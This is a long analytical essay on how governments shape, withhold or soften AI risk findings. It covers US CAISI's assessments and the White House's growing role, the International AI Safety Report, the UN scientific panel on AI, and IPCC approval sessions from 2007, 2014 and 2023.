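There are also ordinary reasons why the public record is made up of Chinese models. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of them. CAISI can download an open-weight model like anyone else and owes its developer no confidentiality, whereas US companies hand over unreleased models on agreed terms. A wish to protect US companies from bad publicity would produce the same record, so one cannot infer the motive from it. The Action Plan doesn't fully explain the record either, because the passage Khanna quoted from it specifically mentions "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which CAISI's 2026 reports do not cover.

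Accounts of the halt have tended to exaggerate it. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that officials told CAISI in June to stop or pause, that its assessments of Chinese models resumed in July, and that NIST's list shows no standalone assessment of a US model since the Biden years. On 13 August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify reports that CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports", in a letter that also cited the assessment of Kimi K3 CAISI had published three weeks earlier. On 8 November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that overlooks both July assessments. NIST's list now also includes two guidance documents under the center's new name, one on responding to incidents and one on uplift studies, though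 these may have come out after the story.

### The testing framework

The 60 days that Trump's order allowed ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework for testing new models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited companies to discuss it the next day. On 10 September CBS News reported that the public still had no copy.

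Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, relayed the concern that secrecy might conceal manipulation or corruption, which is an allegation and not a finding. The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages of records. The critic Gary Marcus received a copy and reported the release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

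This is better evidence of withholding than exists for the June halt, because an official confirmed that the framework was finished and Cairncross's office put its refusal in a letter. The government withheld rules for testing rather than a test result, but those rules matter to anyone trying to interpret a result. If the NSA's director decides that a model is not a "covered frontier model", outsiders cannot tell whether it fell far below the threshold or just missed it, or whether the threshold was sensible. Participation is voluntary under the executive order, so its text does not support Marcus's description of the framework as a way of deciding which models companies can release. A company might still find it hard to release a model after the NSA had objected in private.

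### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

On 29 September Trump issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order to "replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies must now say "Super Intelligence", or SI. The legal definition of artificial intelligence stayed the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the new term covers the same systems.

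NIST complied quickly. Its topic page on the subject, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST last modified it on 30 September, the day after the order. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its draft guide to uplift studies is called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The government has also applied the term retroactively. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 programme for exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack".

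Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. The government uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, to include even spam filters. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond adopts the president's term for a think tank's policy programme but keeps a version of the researchers' meaning. Hammond describes artificial intelligence as an umbrella term that includes chess engines and spam filters, and uses Super Intelligence for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects.

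How the renaming affects a risk report depends on what the reader knows. A reader who takes "SI" in Hammond's sense will assume that a guide to "SI-driven uplift" concerns systems much more powerful than today's chatbots, so for them the renaming is a hardening. For a reader who knows that "SI" just means AI, it is closer to a coarsening, because it removes a useful distinction. CAISSI will need another term if it ever tests a system that is superintelligent in the older sense.

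The renaming is unusual in the American AI record because both the political instruction and the change in technical language are public. It did not require changing any score, interval or caveat. It shows that NIST will change its technical terms within a day when the president openly orders it, but not that NIST would change a finding if an official asked in private.

### Reporting to the White House

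Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information's source, a White House official, said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would date their role to about April, before the June halt, and would explain why Budd wrote to them and not to Lutnick.

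In November, the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI. The two news reports differ on whether officials will change jobs or only answer to someone new, but both describe a growing White House role. Because the AP relied on former officials and the other report on serving ones, the change in reporting lines is fairly well supported, though the administration has not published a document describing it.

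The Commerce Department's limits on refusing publication, and its appeal procedure, apply to the department's own managers, so it is unclear what a scientist could do about an informal request from Cairncross's office.

CAISI has also had few settled leaders who could resist such a request. The administration removed Collin Burns as director in April after four days. Fall, the next director, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since then. Because he holds both posts, a draft that would normally pass from the center's director to the head of NIST now gets one fewer independent check before it reaches political appointees.

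### The case for secrecy and the fear of edited findings

The security argument for withholding results is serious. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". Detailed results could show an attacker which model to use and for what. A published threshold could show a foreign developer how close its own model was to reaching it. Even Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, allowed that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own.

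These reasons are much stronger for attack methods and test questions than for overall scores. In July the government published hacking scores for leading US models, including Mythos Preview, so someone had evidently judged them safe to release, even though concern about misuse of Anthropic's Mythos was part of the background to the June halt. Fear of helping criminals also doesn't explain why the assessments that came out were of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The argument that defenders most need warnings about those models is an argument for publishing. The Just Security contributor, who wants tough restrictions on Chinese AI, similarly argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

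Opinions on the White House's role also differ. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Just Security's contributor estimates that $60 million would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models and other work. A well-funded center whose findings reach the president might do more to reduce risk than an independent one whose findings nobody in power reads. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has asked for it to have more money and support.

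Critics see the same closeness as a threat. The Associated Press reported that they worry findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The June instruction and the results held back in 2025 are some evidence of muting, but there is no evidence of altering so far. No current or former official quoted in these accounts describes a changed number, a deleted caveat or a softened judgement, and the critics are predicting what the new arrangement might lead to.

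The fear is still reasonable because a veto brings bargaining power. The nine days between the completion of the GLM-5.2 assessment and its release left time for officials to ask for changes, but also for ordinary proofreading. Officials will have more opportunities to ask for changes. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Protect Democracy's lawsuit is unlikely to show whether officials changed an evaluation, since it seeks the rules for testing models, and winning it would not produce a draft to compare with the published version.

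## International AI reports on which governments advise but do not approve

Governments have less control over the two main international reports on AI risk than the US government has over CAISI's tests. No government has to approve the text of the *International AI Safety Report* or the annual report of a new United Nations panel before publication, but governments created both and choose many of the people involved.

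### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat is based at AISI, and Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

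The rules for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The UN, the EU, the OECD and each country that attended the Bletchley summit may each nominate one person to an advisory panel. Some nominees are closer to government than others. On the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, Canada's nominee is its Chief Science Advisor and Brazil's is a professor at the University of São Paulo. Members are also expected to promote the findings at home, so Britain evidently hoped for some of the commitment that formal approval is supposed to produce.

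Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel of government nominees and to senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies. For the 2026 edition, the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the developers of the models under discussion reviewed the same draft as the government nominees.

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and secretariat first try to resolve disputes by bringing the panel to a consensus, and if they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. If a nominee objected to the statement that a model "would probably give real help" to a modestly skilled attacker, a superior in a clearance chain could refuse to publish the report unless it said "might". Under these rules, the Chair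 can keep "probably" and offer the nominee a footnote, so readers see both judgements. The rules applied only to the first report and were due for review before any others. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page, updated in July 2025 while the second edition was under way, still describes the option to record dissent.

Because the writers have "full discretion", no government can insist on a word, but governments can still influence the text. The British government picked the Chair and can decide whether to commission another edition. The secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. The panel also helps shape the report's scope, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Writers who want many countries to support the report also have a reason to practice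 anticipatory editing, leaving out sentences that might lose a country's support. No evidence has emerged that they did this, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because the rules do not require anyone to publish the drafts or the panel's comments.

### How the second edition words an uncertain risk

The treatment of biological weapons illustrates how the writers handle uncertainty when no government controls the wording. In their list of changes since the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that advances in AI's scientific abilities "have heightened concerns" about such weapons. As evidence, they report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices.

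"Could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests. It would be true of a model that gives a novice a great deal of help, but also of a harmless model given a weak test. Policymakers can learn from the sentence that concern has grown since the first edition. But it has no likelihood or confidence level in the IPCC's sense, so an approver who wanted to soften it would have little to remove.

Bengio and colleagues treat disagreement about the future differently. For the second edition, they used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. The executive summary calls it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is wide, and a reader of the summary cannot tell which outcome most experts expect.

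The second edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A footnote explains that the writers chose to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Without it, readers might have suspected that a government had asked for the cuts.

### The American refusal

When the second edition came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed to the press that the United States had not backed it. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international projects. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January.

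The 2024 rules contain no signing step, so it is unclear what the United States declined to sign. Its refusal is visible in the list of 29 countries that nominated panel members, which includes China but not the United States.

There is no public evidence that the refusal changed the text. Bengio did not disclose what the Americans had asked for or whether the writers had agreed to any of it. The final version may well include some of the American feedback, since the writers were free to accept good suggestions from anyone. No account mentions an earlier threat to withdraw, though such a threat might have led the writers to soften a sentence.

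The report did not need every government's consent, so it could be published without the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Had consent been required, the United States could have delayed the report or bargained over its wording. Bengio regretted the lack of US support, saying that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### The United Nations panel

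Governments have even less formal power over the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce one summary report a year and present it at an annual meeting of governments on AI. Its co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear member states' views. The resolution does not provide for governments to review, amend or approve drafts.

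The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Its members also promise not to take instructions from any government.

Governments had no vote on the text, so they argued about the panel's membership. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's ties to state institutions. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, Newsday reported. Two Americans still sit on the panel because a member's own government cannot veto the appointment.

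Governments also restricted the panel's subject matter in advance. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, and the panel interprets this as also excluding biological and chemical risks in the military domain. The panel therefore could not write findings about AI-designed weapons in a state's arsenal, so officials had no need to delete them.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the panel's members had "full discretion" over its content. They describe the text as "a broad consensus" and do not expect every member to endorse every point. Three UN University staff helped edit and draft the report. They answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administration, an arrangement meant to protect the panel's independence.

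The panel's wording on biological weapons differs from that of the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel writes that, according to studies, AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using engineered biological agents. This is firmer than the report's "could not rule out", but the same sentence calls the extent of the risk "poorly understood" and appears in a list of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The two texts are five months apart and have different writers, and neither needed government approval. Since differences of this size can arise without political pressure, a similar change between a report's draft and its approved version does not by itself prove such pressure.

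In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accept that they have no evidence of capture but argue that the panel has not shown how it is independent. They find it unclear whether governments filter its reports as they do the IPCC's. The resolution and the *FAQ* are clearer about formal approval than this suggests. Their criticism of how the panel handles disagreement is stronger. The panel is supposed to document scientific disagreements, but readers of its report learn only that a broad consensus exists, not which points members disputed or how they settled them. In February, the British representative urged the panel to agree on and publish rules for managing differences of opinion. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to use calibrated language.

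Governments keep some power over the panel's future. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, support it with money or services, though the report does not give the amounts. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at a review in 2027. The panel's next annual report is due that May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so its members will be writing for some of the governments that decide whether it continues.

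### The debate over an "IPCC for AI"

Both reports depart from the IPCC, the model that many people had in mind when they first called for an international body on AI risk. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) was inspired by the IPCC. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, with the IPCC and the scientific bodies on biodiversity and ozone as possible models. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* called for an "independent, expert-led body", which is in some tension with the IPCC model because governments approve the IPCC's summaries.

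The best argument for approval is that governments find it harder to disown findings, or dismiss them as foreign propaganda, after their officials have gone through each sentence with the authors and agreed to it. Researchers at the German think tank SWP (2025) argue that the IPCC's value lies partly in these discussions, which lead to a consensus with political as well as scientific standing. The discussions might matter even more for AI because, as the UN panel points out, most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) adds that the IPCC's scientists can veto government edits that misrepresent the science, so governments gain a stake in the text without full control of it.

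Some governments also support the argument. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and describes its position in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore findings from scientists who are completely cut off from governments. Keeping governments out also doesn't remove every outside interest, because four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

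The first argument for not requiring government approval is speed. IPCC assessment cycles last six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's cycles last about three, according to Oweke, while the UN panel wrote its first report in a few months. Approval explains only part of that difference, since the longer cycles also allow much more thorough scientific review. But an AI report delayed by even one year would describe models that few people still used.

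Approval by consensus would also give the most power to the governments with the most to lose. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Either country could block an unwelcome sentence about its own companies' models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop on measuring AI risk, reports that participants predicted an IPCC for AI would come under pressure to present risks conservatively. They pointed to the IPCC, arguing that its consensus structure had exposed it to political pressure and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change. Those observations don't establish that governments caused the understatement, because cautious scientists could have produced it in their first drafts.

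The American case offers limited support to either side of the debate over government approval. Supporters of approval can point out that the United States walked away from a report it had no power to shape, but its reasons for refusing to back the *International AI Safety Report* are unknown. Its stated objection to the UN panel was that AI governance is not the UN's business, which a vote on the wording would not have resolved. Approval might have kept the Americans involved, or it might have let them weaken the text before leaving.

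Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended two coordinated reports, an independent one with technical depth and a UN one with political legitimacy, and warned that linking them too closely could slow or compromise the independent one. The current arrangement is roughly the same, except that governments approve neither report.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested replacing the requirement for consensus with voting. An Advisory Council would review the panel's annual report and could amend its language by a two-thirds vote. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, but two thirds would be enough. If it had 30 members, 20 could rewrite a sentence and 11 could block the report. No country could stop publication alone, but two thirds of the council could change a finding over everyone else's objections, unless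 the scientists also had a veto.

| Report | Governments' power over the text | If one government rejects a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Comments through nominees | The Chair can keep it, and the nominee can record a dissent |
| UN panel's annual report | None before publication | It stays |
| Oxford proposal | Amendment and approval by two thirds | It stays unless two thirds vote to change it |
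| IPCC summary | Line-by-line approval by consensus | Governments cannot approve it as it stands |

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of the Oxford plan, suggests publishing the panel's half-yearly reports first as preliminary drafts. The existing AI reports lack this feature. The annual summary would build on the half-yearly reports, so if the council changed a finding, outsiders could compare its version with what the scientists had written.

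## What observers saw in IPCC approval sessions

IPCC approval sessions have outside witnesses, unlike the clearance of AI evaluations. When governments go through a Summary for Policymakers (SPM) sentence by sentence, the scientists who drafted it and note-takers from IISD's reporting service are in the room. Social scientists have also sat in on sessions and interviewed participants. From these accounts, outsiders can often learn who asked for a change, what reason they gave and how the authors answered.

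### How a sentence gets approved

Governments influence a report long before the approval session. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that they first approve its outline, and that some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even at that stage. The authors then write by themselves, and governments comment on the draft chapters and the draft SPM. Hughes (2024) reports in *The Politics of Approval* that the authors have roughly two weeks to revise the SPM after a final round of comments. Delegates often get the revised version a day before the session opens, and sometimes only an hour before. The chairs time the release carefully, because an early one gives governments time to prepare objections and a late one means the week starts with complaints.

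The written comments also show authors which objections to expect. Authors check whether they can defend each statement and whether it crosses some government's red line. De Pryck writes that this can lead to self-censorship, though authors sometimes decide to keep a statement and argue for it.

An approval session usually lasts about a week. Staff project the text on a screen, and the people who wrote the passage under discussion sit beside the chair and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each one fits the underlying report. If a few countries are still dissatisfied, the chair sends them with the authors to a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in its own room. Delegates from one developed and one developing country lead it jointly. A contact group can run for days. Its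 wording then returns to the plenary, where any delegation can object again. A sentence passes when nobody asks for the floor, so consensus requires only that no government is still objecting, and some governments may not believe the sentence.

If someone keeps objecting to a sentence, it can be deleted, or the SPM can record the disagreement, as the rules allow, for example in a footnote. Delegates dislike seeing their country named in a footnote and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. Hughes writes that in 1995 Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in one.

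IPCC authors can usually keep out a claim that the chapters contradict, because governments would expose the IPCC to severe criticism if they changed a statement without the authors' consent. The authors have much less power to keep an accurate sentence in. If one government refuses every version of it, they can only persuade, compromise or threaten. The philosopher John Broome, an IPCC author whose account De Pryck quotes, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary. The authors threatened to resign, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

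Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the chapters and the longer Technical Summary, which means they agree that these give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without debating each line. According to the IPCC's factsheet on the procedure, the IPCC may later change the accepted text only for minor editing or to make it consistent with the approved summary, and it must list the consistency changes in writing. An edit to the summary can therefore lead to changes in the chapters.

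Fewer countries also shape the consensus than the IPCC's 195 members would suggest. Hughes counted 177 countries that had attended at least one of five major approval sessions, and 104 of them typically sent one delegate, who could attend only one contact group at a time. In the three working group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

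### The confidence dispute in Brussels, 2007

In April 2007, the IPCC's Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change, met in Brussels to approve its summary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007*, written by IISD's note-takers, counts 366 participants. Nearly 50 lead authors were there to defend the text.

The argument people remember was over the first main finding, printed in bold. In it, the authors expressed "very high confidence" that climate change was affecting many natural systems. China, backed by Saudi Arabia, asked for "high confidence" instead. The IPCC (2007) defined its confidence levels by odds, a practice it dropped from its guidance in 2010. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, and "high confidence" meant about 8 in 10. Removing "very" would have raised the stated chance of error from at most 1 in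 10 to about 2 in 10.

France, Austria, Belgium, Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada all opposed changing what the authors had assessed. Britain offered to replace the confidence level with a likelihood, "very likely", but China refused. The authors explained that several independent lines of evidence pointed the same way, and that because each deserved high confidence by itself, together they deserved more. This can be right if the lines of evidence really are independent. Starting from an even chance, two that each justify odds of 4 to 1 (80%) together justify odds of 16 to 1 (about 94%).

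If the lines of evidence share a weakness, the combined figure should be lower. A critic could have pointed to one, since about 28,000 of the 29,000 data series behind the summary's global comparison came from European studies. But the Bulletin does not record China making this argument against the label. China said that scientists in its delegation disagreed.

By early Friday the two sides were deadlocked. The authors asked for a footnote stating their own "very high" confidence if the plenary removed "very". They also asked to record a formal protest, saying that no government had before questioned sound, widely used methods and the authors' work in this way. Cynthia Rosenzweig, a NASA scientist, filed a protest and left the building before returning to make peace, according to Fox News' *Scientists*, an account based partly on what an Associated Press reporter saw. The interpreters had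 gone home at two in the morning. David Karoly, another author, told reporters that the whole report had come very close to rejection, according to the Associated Press's *Climate report predicts poorest will suffer most from global warming changes* (2007).

The United States then suggested deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest. Japan wanted a footnote giving the authors' view, and the authors strongly supported it. The plenary accepted the American proposal and did not add the footnote.

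The campaign website DeSmogBlog obtained a leaked draft and printed it beside the final text in *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007). The draft sentence it printed matches the Bulletin's description. The IPCC (2007) published the approved sentence.

| Part of the sentence | Draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Where | "on all continents and in some oceans" | "from all continents and most oceans" |
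| What is happening | "Many natural systems" are "being affected by regional climate changes, particularly temperature increases" | "many natural systems are being affected by regional climate changes, particularly temperature increases" |
| Introduced by | Nothing | "Observational evidence" that "shows" it |
| Confidence | "very high confidence" | None |

China and Saudi Arabia had wanted a less certain sentence, but the one they accepted presents the finding as plain fact. To readers who don't know the IPCC's vocabulary, it sounds more certain than the draft, so for them the edit is a hardening. For specialists it is a coarsening, because it removes information. They would see that the next finding, on snow and ice, has "high confidence" and that a later one, on land species, has "very high confidence", and they would have to guess why the main finding has no label. Newspapers reported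 that governments had watered the report down, which is a fair account of what two governments tried to do but a poor description of this sentence. The change from "some oceans" to "most oceans" made the claim broader, and the Bulletin records no argument about it.

The authors' confidence level still appeared elsewhere. In the Technical Summary, the IPCC repeated the approved sentence word for word and added "(very high confidence)". The first chapter of the full report gives the same confidence level for a nearly identical finding. But the IPCC's short synthesis of the whole 2007 assessment, which governments approved that November, repeats the sentence without a confidence level. Anyone who read only the approved summaries could not learn how sure the authors were.

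Some objections to confidence labels were sound. The draft gave "very high confidence" to a finding on marine and freshwater life, but China pointed out that two of the three examples beneath it had only "high confidence". Australia advised erring on the side of caution, and the plenary agreed on "high". China also questioned a statement that "more than 90%" of the data series were consistent with a warming world. After the authors explained the numbers, delegates settled on "more than 89%".

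India objected to a line about Himalayan glaciers disappearing and proposed "recede" instead, while the American delegation noticed apparently inconsistent dates in the underlying report. The plenary accepted "recede" and removed the confidence level. In 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the chapter's date for the glaciers' disappearance was poorly substantiated, so the governments' softer wording was better supported on this point than the chapter.

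Other losses in Brussels had more to do with lack of time. Delegates did not reach the last two sections until after ten on the final night. The United States, with Saudi support, proposed deleting a whole section on the systems, sectors and regions most at risk. The American delegate did not object to its substance, but said that it repeated other sections and that time was short. France complained about removing text at the request of one or two countries, and at least seven other delegations also opposed the deletion, but the section was deleted. A table of regional impacts was also dropped, after its contact group had spent two hours on Africa alone. When a deadline is close, a delegation that is willing to lose a passage has an advantage over one that wants to keep it.

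### Uncertainty rules as a bargaining tool

The confidence scale let China ask for the next level down without naming a study it disputed or proposing a different finding. In *Uncertainty* (2022), O'Reilly argues that delegates use the IPCC's calibrated language "cynically, as a diplomatic tool", and gives examples from the 2021 online session that approved the summary on physical climate science.

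The Saudi delegation opened that session by pointing to passages without calibrated language and asking for more clarity about the uncertainty of models. It then objected to the statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. India added that confidence in human influence differed between parts of the system. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the co-chair, answered that the statement was factual, and the authors agreed. The compromise kept "unequivocally" but made the claim more specific by replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land".

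In another exchange, Saudi Arabia opposed the word "dominant" because it was not on the IPCC's list of terms, but preferred "main", which isn't a calibrated term either. It also argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" and not "very likely". "Likely" starts at 66% on the IPCC's scale, so Saudi Arabia misapplied the scale, at least in the Bulletin's condensed version of the argument.

Such objections are easy to make, and each takes time to answer. O'Reilly found that the Saudi delegation demanded numbers to slow the session and to cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. She also found that it regularly pushed to delete statements when its concerns could not be met. Demands for numbers work best against findings that rest on judgement.

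Germany, by contrast, wanted stronger wording. It asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface instead of stating it as fact. The authors kept the qualifier because natural variability could mask the difference in the near term. O'Reilly observes that a claim becomes fact when its calibrated language is removed. In 2021 the authors would allow that only where they thought the evidence justified it, whereas in Brussels the label had been dropped because nobody could agree on which one to use.

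O'Reilly also suggests that the IPCC's growing use of confidence terms is partly a response to this kind of questioning. If so, an approver can change how scientists write about uncertainty without winning an argument during the approval session.

### The lost figures of 2014

In April 2014, governments removed entire findings from a summary when the IPCC's Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions, met in Berlin to approve its part of the fifth assessment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that representatives of 107 countries attended. The draft had figures showing emissions by country income group. According to Carbon Brief, the missing material showed that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off during the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had grown rapidly.

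A government could want the figures removed even if it thought they were correct. The climate treaties of the 1990s divided the world into developed countries, which had to lead on cutting emissions, and all other countries. At the time of the session, governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and many developed countries wanted to revisit that division. Hughes reports that the countries that opposed the income groups said they were worried policymakers would use the summary in those negotiations.

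Both sides had used real statistics in their written comments. One comment, which Hughes links to the position of developed countries, pointed out that developing countries accounted for 48% of cumulative emissions from 1850 to 2010. China complained that the draft focused on 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. China looks like the main problem in a chart of that decade, but Europe and the United States look worse if the chart shows emissions per person since 1850. Choosing between these charts is similar to choosing the comparison model in an AI evaluation.

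A contact group worked on the problem for three days without resolving it. Delegates then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs from the Summary for Policymakers (SPM). The deleted findings concerned who was causing a risk, not how large it was, so the edit doesn't fit neatly under softening. Governments also didn't withhold the findings altogether, because the figures remained in the chapters and the Technical Summary, where, as RealClimate (2014) noted, government representatives may not intervene. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* likewise explains that a session without consensus can delete parts of the SPM but leaves the chapters unchanged. Several authors also published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*.

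Raman (2014), in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*, reports that twelve developing countries, including Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia, registered reservations about the underlying report and the Technical Summary at the same meeting. Because governments accept these documents rather than approve them, the countries could record their objections but could not remove the figures.

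A section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, one of its authors, wrote that the process removed whatever was "uncomfortable for any one individual government", which meant almost 75% of the text (quoted in National Geographic, 2014). Stavins published the deleted section on a personal blog. David Victor, an author of the income figures, told the magazine that diplomats and scientists would be more firmly separated in an ideal world.

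### Solar and wind costs in 2023

Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment in Switzerland in March 2023. The draft stated that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia objected strongly. The approved version states that "maintaining emission-intensive systems may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than moving to low-emission ones. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* quotes both versions from an Axios analysis of the Bulletin's notes.

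This is a clearer case of softening than the one in Brussels. "Is" became "may be", "many regions" became "some regions and sectors", and "low emission systems" replaced solar and wind. Inside Climate News does not report why Saudi Arabia objected. The draft compared the price of electricity with the price of energy in general, which a neutral editor might have questioned, but fixing that flaw would not have required any of the three changes. The approved summary kept nearby figures showing that unit costs fell by 85% for solar energy and 55% for wind between 2010 and 2019. Readers could still learn that solar and wind had become much cheaper, but that passage no longer stated that they were now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places.

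The objection fits a pattern. Hughes found seven recorded occasions in the 2022 session on cutting emissions when Saudi Arabia asked to add "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. Unabated fossil fuels are those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so the word limits a statement against fossil fuels to some ways of using them.

### Closed rooms and partial notes

Observers have better access to the plenary than to the smaller meetings where delegates settle the hardest disputes. The Bulletin's writers don't name countries when they report on contact groups and huddles. Stavins wrote that behind closed doors in these small groups, delegates were open about wanting to protect their negotiating positions, so the record has the least detail on the meetings where delegates were most open about their motives. The Associated Press reporter in Brussels saw only the last three and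 a half hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Global warming conference approves report on climate change* quotes a scientist in Brussels who said "the authors lost" but spoke anonymously because the proceedings were confidential.

Hughes notes that accounts of the walkout in Brussels differ. The Bulletin records the authors' protest but no walkout. Some newspapers reported that the author left after governments had lowered the certainty of the statement, but governments eventually removed the certainty label instead.

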